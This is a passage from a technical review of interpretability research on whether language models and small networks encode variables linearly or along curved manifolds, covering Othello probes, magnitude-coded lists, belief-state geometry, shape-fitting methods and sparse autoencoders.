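Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can expose hidden pathways. In four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. They could then switch these pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be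 closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change to the activations alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

Optimisation made the problem worse. When distributed alignment search was trained on models with the more easily detected kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task went through those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These maps were linear, and a nonlinear map has even more freedom to use such pathways.

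Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it covers in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test usually identified pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%.

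In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, which is reassuring about ordinary patching on simple tasks. But the same check missed almost all the planted pathways that kept each neuron within its range, so it cannot rule out natural pathways of that kind.

### Whether large models need nonlinear maps

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. They kept this judgement in a later revision that cites work from 2026. They count the weekday ring as linear because it lies in a plane.

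The judgement still seems to hold under that definition. Evidence for curved codes has grown. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), for example, steering a model's estimate of a distribution's mean along a straight line distorted its predictions much more than steering along a fitted curve. But like the ring, such a curve may lie in a flat subspace that a rotation could isolate. Linear maps also remain competitive. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, look for a low-dimensional flat subspace, and their method performs about as well as supervised alignment on the benchmark that Arad and colleagues used.

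*From Directions to Regions* (2026) comes closer to challenging this judgement. Its method describes activations by their local geometry instead of a single set of directions. It isolated a city's continent better than distributed alignment search did, and scored within two points of it on the other tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. A higher score alone would not overturn the judgement, since a more flexible method may score higher for the reasons Sutter and colleagues give. A convincing counterexample would be a variable that no flat subspace isolates, but that a nonlinear map can change correctly for values absent from its training data.

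## Nonlinear codes in small networks with known variables

When researchers train a small network on a task they designed, they can calculate the true value of every variable in the task. They can then use those values to check a claim about how the network encodes a variable, which is rarely possible in a large language model.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's input was only the list of squares played, not the state of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this,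 because a network trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they misclassified on a network with random weights. Adding a hidden layer to the probe cut the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe still misclassified about 25% of squares on the random network, so the low error was not simply due to the probe computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

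That left them with no direction to add, so they edited the board with the probe's gradient:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(h), B')}{\partial h}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the board that the probe decodes from the activation $h$, $B'$ is the desired board, $L$ measures how far the decoded board is from the desired one, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit over five layers because later layers partly restored the original disc. After the edit, the network made an average of 0.12 errors in predicting the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach.

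A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours", which revealed the linear code mentioned earlier. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for colour labels and 98.7% for the nonlinear probe.

Arithmetic explains the difference. Let $s$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product $st$ is then +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. If the network stores $s$ and $t$ along separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives their product. When the four combinations are equally common, black and white discs even have the same average activation, like the two values on concentric circles. A probe with a hidden layer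 can compute the product, so part of the nonlinearity was in the probe. The gradient edits still worked because $t$ is fixed within a single position, so changing a disc's colour there is the same as changing its owner.

With the right labels, vector addition was enough to make the edits. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer and averaged 0.10 errors, about as few as with the gradient method. For removing a disc, addition gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

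They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give the example of a model that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for the distance would find a nonlinear code, even though the squared distance is encoded linearly. One worry is that a researcher could redefine any variable until its code became linear. In Othello, the new definition was simple, suited the symmetry of the game, and predicted which edits would work, which is much stronger evidence than a high probe score.

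The old score of 75% means very little, because a predictor that ignores all flips can beat it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built such a predictor, which is given only which player placed each disc. It got the colour right on 80% of squares, while Garg's linear probe for colour scored 74%. For "mine" and "yours", the same predictor scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, so that probe must be using information about flips.

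Readable boards are also fairly common. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled boards. But a network may not use the board that can be read from it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network also had a linear board code and played legal moves about 95% of the time, but its choice of move did not depend on that code. In the eight-layer network, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, as if the network had a second way of finding them. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads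 to the same board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite this result as a warning about board probes.

Small changes to the rules can also affect whether editing works. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports that every editing method worked under the standard rules. In a variant with simpler placement and no flipping, a single probe could still read the board at every move, but steering with it failed. The same happened in Rayworld, a task with continuous positions. Edits in Rayworld did succeed with a map fitted in the opposite direction, from the true state to the activations, although it explained only 32–58% of their variance.

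### Lists stored by magnitude

In Othello a better label removed the nonlinearity. Nobody has found such a label for the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which mark a token's place in a list by size. These networks read up to nine tokens, each one of 30 symbols, and then repeat them, receiving their own previous output as input at each step. They are gated recurrent units, which update a single state $h$ as follows:

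$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

The candidate $u_t$ depends on the new token and the old state, and the gate $z_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters each dimension of the state. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, different gates shut sharply at different times, so each token stays in its own set of dimensions. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token spreads over the whole state at a smaller scale than the one before.

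Csordás and colleagues also built a toy version in which each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. After the list b, d, d, the state is

$$h = e_b + 0.4\,e_d + 0.16\,e_d = e_b + 0.56\,e_d$$

The strongest token is b, so the network outputs it. That output becomes the next input, and the network subtracts $e_b$, which leaves $0.56\,e_d$. It then outputs d and subtracts $0.4\,e_d$, and the remaining $0.16\,e_d$ produces the last d. This works for any scale factor below 0.5, because each token's coefficient is then larger than the sum of all later ones.

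The example also shows why a linear probe fails. In lists made of one d and two b's, the strength of d is 1, 0.4 or 0.16, depending on whether it comes first, second or third. A probe for "the second token is d" would have to score high at 0.4 and low at both 0.16 and 1, but a linear score can only rise or fall steadily as the strength of d increases.

To change the second token from d to a, one adds $0.4\,(e_a - e_d)$. In the trained networks the scales and token vectors were unknown, so Csordás and colleagues learned them while keeping the network itself frozen. To change the token in place $j$, they computed

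$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

where $E$ holds one learned vector per token, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ have one learned value per dimension. The edit counted as a success if the network then repeated the list with only that token changed.

For comparison, they used a version of distributed alignment search that assigns each rotated dimension to at most one place in the list. A second version looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. The success rates are averages over five networks of each size:

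| Dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the single-token linear edits replaced about half the list and the magnitude edits replaced one token. But for the two smallest sizes, the gap is far too large for this difference to matter. The magnitude edits also needed exponential shrinking. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, they succeeded only 21% of the time.

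Surprisingly, the magnitude edits also worked in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a formula with a different decay rate for each dimension can imitate gates that shut at different times. So even a simple edit that works does not show which code a network uses.

An ordinary nonlinear probe would have missed the magnitude code. In the networks with 64 dimensions, a linear probe recovered 1% of lists and a probe with a hidden layer only 4%. A probe designed for the code, which repeatedly identifies the strongest token and subtracts it, recovered 97%. Changing a token, however, only requires adding a vector. If the researcher knows the token's position, the old token and the new one, the same vector should work whatever the rest of the list contains. The weekday ring, in contrast, is easy to read linearly but hard to change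 that way.

The networks learn this code partly because they lack space. The 270 combinations of token and place far outnumber the 64 dimensions, whereas the magnitude code needs only 30 directions. But networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the list could not remove tokens from the code one at a time, and they learned a linear code instead. In those networks, edits to pairs of tokens succeeded 95% of the time.

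The magnitude code also suits only lists that the network recalls in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues think the code could arise in transformers but did not test any. The nearest evidence is in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, which suggests that magnitude carries some information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree.

### Beliefs arranged in a fractal

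The third case has the most intricate geometry and, as it turns out, a linear code. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is the belief state. After a token $x$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $\eta$ to

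$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting $x$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a process has three states, each with its own letter. At each step it stays in its state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. The state it arrives in then emits its own letter 85% of the time and each other letter 7.5% of the time. An observer who starts with no information and sees A assigns the states probabilities (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes these to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B changes them to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

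Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each letter maps the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy inside itself, and the next letter does the same to that copy. After many letters, the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs and found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training and held on the 80% of data left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting.

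A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. No single layer held the full geometry, but all the layers together did, and distances between activations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The task does not require a linear code, because an earlier transformer with hand-set weights solved this process perfectly without a linear belief code. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that trained recurrent networks also have a linear belief code. A linear code is still convenient because, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, the probability of any future sequence is a linear function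 of the belief.

Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs, but Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did so in the same trained network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. The plane from an ordinary regression decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, but edits within it hardly changed the output. A regression with a penalty on large weights decoded them with about forty times the squared error, yet edits based on it brought the predictions close to the correct ones, with an average squared error of 0.002 against 0.214.

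The formula for the weights explains why. Along each principal direction of the activations, the regression assigns the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\lambda$ the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which activations barely vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Testing the probe on new data did not expose the problem. Birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B gave a similar result: edits along the ordinary probe's direction did no better than leaving the model alone, and edits along the penalised one roughly halved the error. Emneby and colleagues had, however, chosen the penalty by how well the edits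 worked.

If a variable can be decoded well with a linear probe but steering along the probe's direction fails, the variable may therefore still have a linear code, and the probe's direction may just be a poor one for steering. This could have happened in Rayworld, though nobody seems to have checked.

The penalised edits also show that linear steering can work even when the shape is intricate. Emneby and colleagues steered towards 496 beliefs spread evenly over the triangle, including points in the gaps of the fractal. A point halfway between two beliefs is itself a valid belief, unlike a point halfway between two days on the weekday ring. The correct predictions for that belief are also halfway between those for the other two.

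### Why small networks do not settle the question for large ones

Even a single trained network with a magnitude code refutes the claim that networks store every variable along its own direction. Small networks are also good for testing tools, since the right answer is known. But they are a poor basis for predicting which code a large model will use. The recurrent networks used a different code when they had more dimensions or no longer received their own outputs, and the Othello networks needed more than one layer for their moves to depend on the board code.

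It is unclear what these results imply for large language models. Larger recurrent networks had linear codes, which suggests that large language models should too. But Csordás and colleagues point out that a language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, so it may be as short of space as their smallest networks.

The gap is even wider for beliefs. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. The researchers expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version, and nobody knows what information that version would retain. Researchers also cannot calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so they cannot fit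 the same regression. Experiments on pretrained models have to use much simpler beliefs, such as an estimate of a distribution's mean.

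## Curved representations found with labelled examples

In a pretrained language model, researchers can still control a variable, such as the day of the week, by writing prompts that set it to each of its values. Most reports of curved representations in language models come from such experiments.

### From prompts to a plot

The researcher writes a template with a gap, fills the gap with each value of the variable, and records the activation at a chosen token and layer. For example, *Spokes, not a Ring* fills 20 templates with each of the seven days, producing sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". It then averages the 20 activations for each day to get seven centroids.

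Each centroid still has thousands of coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the centroids vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The researcher plots the centroids along the first two or three of these directions and looks for a shape.

A variable is visible in such a plot only if it is among the main differences between the prompts, so templates keep everything else similar. When prompts in the same study varied both the clock time and the day, the first component mostly tracked the time, and the weekday ring appeared in the second and third components.

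### Scoring candidate shapes

PCA gives no measure of how much better a circle fits than a line. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method that does. Supervised multidimensional scaling starts from a guess about the shape, which the researcher writes as a formula for the distance between two values. Suppose the variable is the date, and the label $y$ runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. If dates lie on a line, the distance between two of them is $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$. If they lie on a circle of radius 1, it is

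$$d_{ij} = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1-\delta)\big)$$

New Year's Eve and New Year's Day are as far apart as possible on the line but share a point on the circle, where the date furthest from 1 January is in early July.

The next step turns these distances into ideal coordinates. Centring the rows and columns of the table of squared distances and multiplying by −1/2 gives the dot products between the ideal points. The leading eigenvectors of that matrix, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, are the coordinates. A regression with a small penalty on large weights then finds a matrix $W$ that maps activations to these coordinates. The score is the stress, calculated on activations that the regression has not seen:

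$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

A perfect fit has a stress of zero. Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, so higher scores are better.

They compared seven shapes on prompts about three people. In one task, each person takes a bus on a different date, and the model has to name the person who goes first. The table shows which shape scored best in five instruction-tuned models: three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B.

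| Variable | Best shape | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 5 of 5 |
| Season | Separate clusters | 5 of 5 |
| Length of a time span | Logarithmic line | 5 of 5 |
| How often something recurs | Logarithmic line | 5 of 5 |
| Date of a historical event | Semicircle | 5 of 5 |
| Time of day | Circle | 4 of 5 |
| Part of the day | Separate clusters | 5 of 5 |

In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map or a cylinder. The agreement between models is impressive, but the logarithmic lines may be an artefact of the prompts, which used time spans spaced roughly logarithmically.

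The margins between shapes are often small. For dates in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the circle scored 2.21, the semicircle 2.04, the straight line 1.73 and separate clusters 0.46. In cross-validation, the winning shape was usually not significantly better than the runner-up, and Tiblias and colleagues separated them only by resampling the data 500 times. Resampling shows that the ranking is stable for these activations, but it adds no new prompts.

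A more basic problem appears with the seasons, where almost any shape fitted well. In the same model, clusters scored 6.42, the semicircle 6.29, the line 6.13 and the circle 5.98. If the centroids of four seasons point in sufficiently independent directions, some linear map will send them to the corners of a square, to four points on a line or to any other arrangement. A good score therefore shows that a linear map can project the activations onto a shape, but not that they already have that shape. A control with randomised labels scored about 0.5, against 2.2 to 2.6 for the real ones, so the method does not find shapes in pure noise, but this control does not rule out good scores from clusters that are merely well separated.

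### Shapes reported so far

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) conducted the widest survey of a single model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and applied PCA. Their templates included "They are {age} years old." with 99 ages, and a sentence about the temperature outside with 150 temperatures. For colours, they used about 900 web colour codes. The colours lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as the other dimension.

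Here are their results beside earlier ones from Engels and colleagues and Modell and colleagues:

| Variable | Reported shape | Model and layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Ring | GPT-2 small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Engels and colleagues |
| Weekday | Ring | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Month | Ring | GPT-2 small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Engels and colleagues |
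| Year | Open, bending curve | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Modell and colleagues |
| Year | Helix | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Age, temperature | Line | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Formality, sentence length | Line | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Colour | Paraboloid | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Geographical coordinates | Branching tree | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | Bhalla and colleagues |

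Researchers use these names loosely, as the entries for years show. Engels and colleagues described the years in GPT-2 as circular, while Modell and colleagues plotted the same years in three dimensions and saw an open curve. Both descriptions may fit the rippled curve that Karkada and colleagues derive from word counts, because a plot of its first two components shows only an open loop. Their theory predicts such a curve for any ordered variable whose words co-occur less often the further apart their values are, so an arc in two dimensions is weak evidence of anything specific to years.

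Several of the shapes are lines, which may be curved. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. They checked that some of the shapes affect the model's output. Moving an activation step by step from one centroid to the next, for example from low temperatures to high ones, smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm".

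### Real songs and places instead of templates

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used the names of 29,503 songs, films and books with known release dates, and of 17,381 places in the United States. The method, called the Manifold Probe, requires no guess about the shape. It looks for a smooth function of the release date that a linear readout of the activations can predict as accurately as possible, then for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Regressing the activations on these functions gives a direction for each, and the curve is

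$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

where $z$ is the date, $f_k$ is the $k$-th function and $u_k$ its direction.

In layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, release dates formed a curve, and a linear readout could roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s along it. Places formed a surface, on which a linear readout could separate many of the states. Linear readouts predicted some of these functions of the date or coordinates more accurately than the date or coordinates themselves, so a standard probe for the year would have missed part of what the model encodes. Adding vectors that trace the curve shifted the years the model gave for famous works.

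Modell tested the readouts on works and places left out of the fit, and the values are much more closely spaced than the seven days of the week. But the method's theory assumes that the release date is independent of everything else in the activation. This is unlikely for songs and films because styles change over time, so the curve may partly represent style.

### Graphs learned within a prompt

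All these shapes reflect what a model learned in training, but a prompt can create new ones. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid or a ring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of these words in which neighbours on the grid or ring followed each other. For each word, they averaged the activations from its occurrences among the last 50 tokens. With enough context, the averages at layer 26 formed the grid or ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26.

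To measure this without a plot, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the average representations of neighbouring words. The total fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing a valid next word.

Averaging could produce part of this picture. If each activation contains a trace of the previous word, which is often a neighbour, a word's average would mix that word with its neighbours, and words close together on the ring would have overlapping mixtures. PCA would then show a ring even if the model had not reorganised the words' meanings. In a preliminary test, however, editing activations along the plotted components affected the model's next-word predictions.

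Another experiment put the seven weekdays on a new ring in shuffled order. At layer 21, the first two components still showed the calendar ring, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context the model followed the new order well, so the most prominent shape was not the one the task required. According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models often form the right geometry for such a graph but cannot use it flexibly.

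### What a visible shape leaves open

Centroids scatter less than the activations they average. If single activations scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, as they do in web text, an average of 20 independent ones would scatter by only 0.65/√20, or about 0.15 of the radius. Seven well-separated centroids can therefore come from seven overlapping clusters of activations. An average can also lie where there are no activations, for example halfway between two clusters.

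Prompt templates can create the structure a researcher is looking for. Tiblias and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B the same birth dates with different questions. At the last token of the prompt, the dates formed a circle when the model had to name the oldest person but clusters when it had to name the one born in summer, so the shape depended on the task as well as the variable. Very similar prompts increase the risk. Pairs of weekday prompts from Engels and colleagues averaged 0.96 on a text-similarity measure where identical texts score 1, while Tiblias and colleagues kept theirs between 0.80 and 0.85. However, the weekday ring is unlikely to be an artefact of templates, because Engels and colleagues also found it using a sparse autoencoder, without labels.

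*Spokes, not a Ring* interpolates a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through the centroids for the seven days of the week. Such a curve exists however the centroids are arranged. As a check, the paper requires the shortest closed route through them to visit the days in calendar order. A random arrangement would rarely pass, because there are 360 possible routes. But the check tests only the order of the seven centroids, not whether the points between them represent anything in the model.

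A clear shape is also poor evidence that the model can use it. Dates formed a better circle in Qwen2.5-3B (3.27) than in Llama-3.2-3B (2.50), but Qwen named the right person only 36% of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing, while Llama did so 81% of the time. To test whether Llama uses the representation, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the date's activation in the first layer. Noise in a two-dimensional subspace found by their method lowered accuracy, but noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This suggests that Llama needs information in that subspace, but it might not use the circle, because noise would lower accuracy in the same way if the model treated each date as a separate item.

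Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers, even though it arranges them in a circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds six to August's number to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than going halfway round the circle. The addition uses features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as suits decimal numbers, and not every 12. Engels and colleagues found that changing a month's position on the circle changes the answer in similar models. The two findings need not contradict each other, since the model could read August's number from the circle before adding. Engels and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U-shape that had no causal role.

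Statistics of the data can explain some shapes without reference to any computation. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the work of Karkada and colleagues to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of musical keys, from how often chords occur together.

Researchers have mapped only about twenty variables in these ways. Nearly all are times, quantities, colours or places, which have an obvious order or distance. Supervised multidimensional scaling requires such a distance to be specified in advance, so it can only compare shapes that someone has thought of. Much of the recent work also comes from one company, Goodfire, whose *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents the papers by Bhalla, Feucht, Wurgaft and their colleagues. Most of the models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest is the 70-billion-parameter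 Llama, which Tiblias and colleagues ran with each weight compressed to four bits.

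## What sparse autoencoders recover from a curved representation

Labelled prompts can only reveal variables that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might find curved representations that nobody was looking for. But it reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of directions, and its training loss is lower when it uses many directions around a circle than when it uses two that span the circle's plane.

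### Why many directions are cheaper than two

Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active directions. The weekday ring from earlier has radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Strengths in a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, so one horizontal and one vertical direction reach only a quarter of the ring from its centre, even though they span its plane. The autoencoder can reach the whole ring by adding a fixed offset to every reconstruction. With an offset of (−1, −1), every day uses both directions, Monday has strengths of 2 and 1, and the total strength averages 2 across the days.

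If each day has its own direction instead, it needs only that direction, at strength 1. Both solutions reconstruct the seven days perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is half as large for the solution with seven directions.

On a full circle, such as the time of day, most points lie between two directions and need both. For $n$ evenly spaced directions, a perfect reconstruction has an average total strength of at least

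$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

which is 1.27 for four directions, 1.07 for seven and 1.03 for ten. Each extra direction lowers the cost a little, until the dictionary needs it for something else. Turning the whole set by a few degrees changes nothing, so the exact directions are arbitrary.

Engels and colleagues trained tiny autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle and found two solutions, depending on how many directions were available. With two directions, the autoencoder used both on every input and shifted the circle with an offset. With ten, the offset almost vanished, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some of them were active on each input.

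### Searching for circles among the directions

Engels and colleagues used this scattering to search for circles. They first needed a test for a genuinely multi-dimensional feature, since any two unrelated directions also span a plane. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. A feature is also reducible if such a split shows it to be a mixture, in which some of the points form a separate group with fewer dimensions, as they would if each breed of dog had its own direction. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

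Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\, P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the lowest mutual information between the two parts across all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit into one thin, straight band. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the band extends on either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. In synthetic examples, the band held 64% of the points of a mixture and 18% of the points of an irreducible feature. The days of the week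 are a borderline case because a line through any two of seven exact points contains 29% of them, so a perfect weekday ring would technically be a mixture.

The search has three steps:

1. Group the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so they should end up in one cluster.
2. Reconstruct activations from one cluster at a time, leaving out inputs on which none of its directions is active.
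3. Plot the reconstructions along pairs of principal components, and calculate the two indices.

On synthetic data with two circles in separate planes, the method recovered both almost exactly. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by eye. Three showed clear circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all the clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. Combining $S$ and $M_\epsilon$ differently put them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months stand out much less reliably than the other two.

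In Mistral 7B, linking sparse autoencoder directions with a similarity of at least 0.5 produced 2,700 clusters. Inspecting about 2,000 of them revealed the days and months again, with "winter" between December and January, but no other obvious case. The weekday plane found this way also worked for patching.

Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few multi-dimensional features. They may have failed to recognise some high-scoring features, most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may simply not be many. With any threshold above zero, the clustering would miss a circle covered by only four directions, because neighbouring directions are at right angles and have a similarity of zero. The fewer directions an autoencoder uses to represent a circle, the less likely this search is to find it.

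### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues worked out more generally how a dictionary of directions can represent a curve. They treat an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on this input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. Bhalla and colleagues use the sum as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

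Under this model, an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of directions spans the flat subspace around it and reconstructs every point on it. A circle has one intrinsic coordinate but lies in a plane, so capturing it takes two directions. The alternative is tiling, in which different directions cover different regions. Tiling can take the form of shattering or dilution:

| Arrangement | Directions for the whole manifold | Directions active at one point |
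|---|---|---|
| Capture | As many as the flat subspace has dimensions | The same group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few, which change from region to region |
| Dilution | Many | Several redundant ones, which overlap with those of nearby points |

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is guaranteed under these conditions:

- The manifold lies in a flat subspace with $k$ dimensions.
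- Exactly $k$ of the dictionary's directions span that subspace.
- No two directions in the dictionary are too similar: every cosine similarity is smaller in size than $1/(2k-1)$.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$.

The $k$ directions then reconstruct the manifold by themselves with an error proportional to $\lambda$.

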